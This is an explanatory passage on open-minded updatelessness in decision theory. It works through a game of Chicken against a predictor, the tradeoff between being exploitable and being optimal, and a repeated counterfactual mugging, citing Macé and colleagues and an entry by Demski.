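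In their main example, Alice plays Chicken against a predictor that moves first but perfectly foresees her policy. If her policy is to go straight whatever it does, a normal predictor swerves. Then she sees the predictor go straight, and it occurs to her for the first time that some predictors are crazy and go straight regardless. Let p be the initial probability she now thinks she should have given to a crazy one. With the payoffs used here, always going straight yields (1 − p) × 1 − 10p = 1 − 11p, and swerving whenever the predictor goes straight yields −1. Alice should therefore swerve if p is above 2/11, or about 18%. (Macé and colleagues give 0 instead of 1 to a driver who goes straight when the other swerves, so their threshold is 10%.)

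If p is 30%, going straight yields −2.3 and swerving yields −1, so an open-minded Alice swerves. A normal predictor can exploit this. It foresees that if it goes straight, she will think of crazy predictors and swerve, so it goes straight and gets 1. Swerving instead of going straight leaves her 2 worse off against a normal predictor but 9 better off against a crazy one.

She could avoid this exploitation by refusing any policy revision that would let an opponent exploit her, but she would then go straight and average −2.3. Macé and colleagues prove that no rule can always be both unexploitable and optimal by the revised initial probabilities, and they prefer optimality. Their preference seems right if Alice trusts her new estimate of p, since she would otherwise accept a large expected loss to deny a normal predictor its gain.

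The example makes the strong assumptions that the predictor knows Alice's entire policy, including how she would respond to an idea she hasn't had yet, and that Alice sees the predictor's move before she acts. The proposal also doesn't settle how she should choose initial probabilities, and Macé and colleagues leave extending it to logical uncertainty for later work.

*Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a reference entry that Demski edited in May 2026, describes the aim more broadly as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence. Demski shows why this is needed with a predictor that repeats counterfactual mugging every week using the same coin toss. A strictly updateless agent pays $100 every week, because paying looks as good each time under its original probabilities as it did the first time.

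An open-minded agent might still choose to become closed-minded. Macé and colleagues point out that other agents may find a fixed policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment. The pressure to commit early could therefore also lead agents to give up the ability to revise their commitments.
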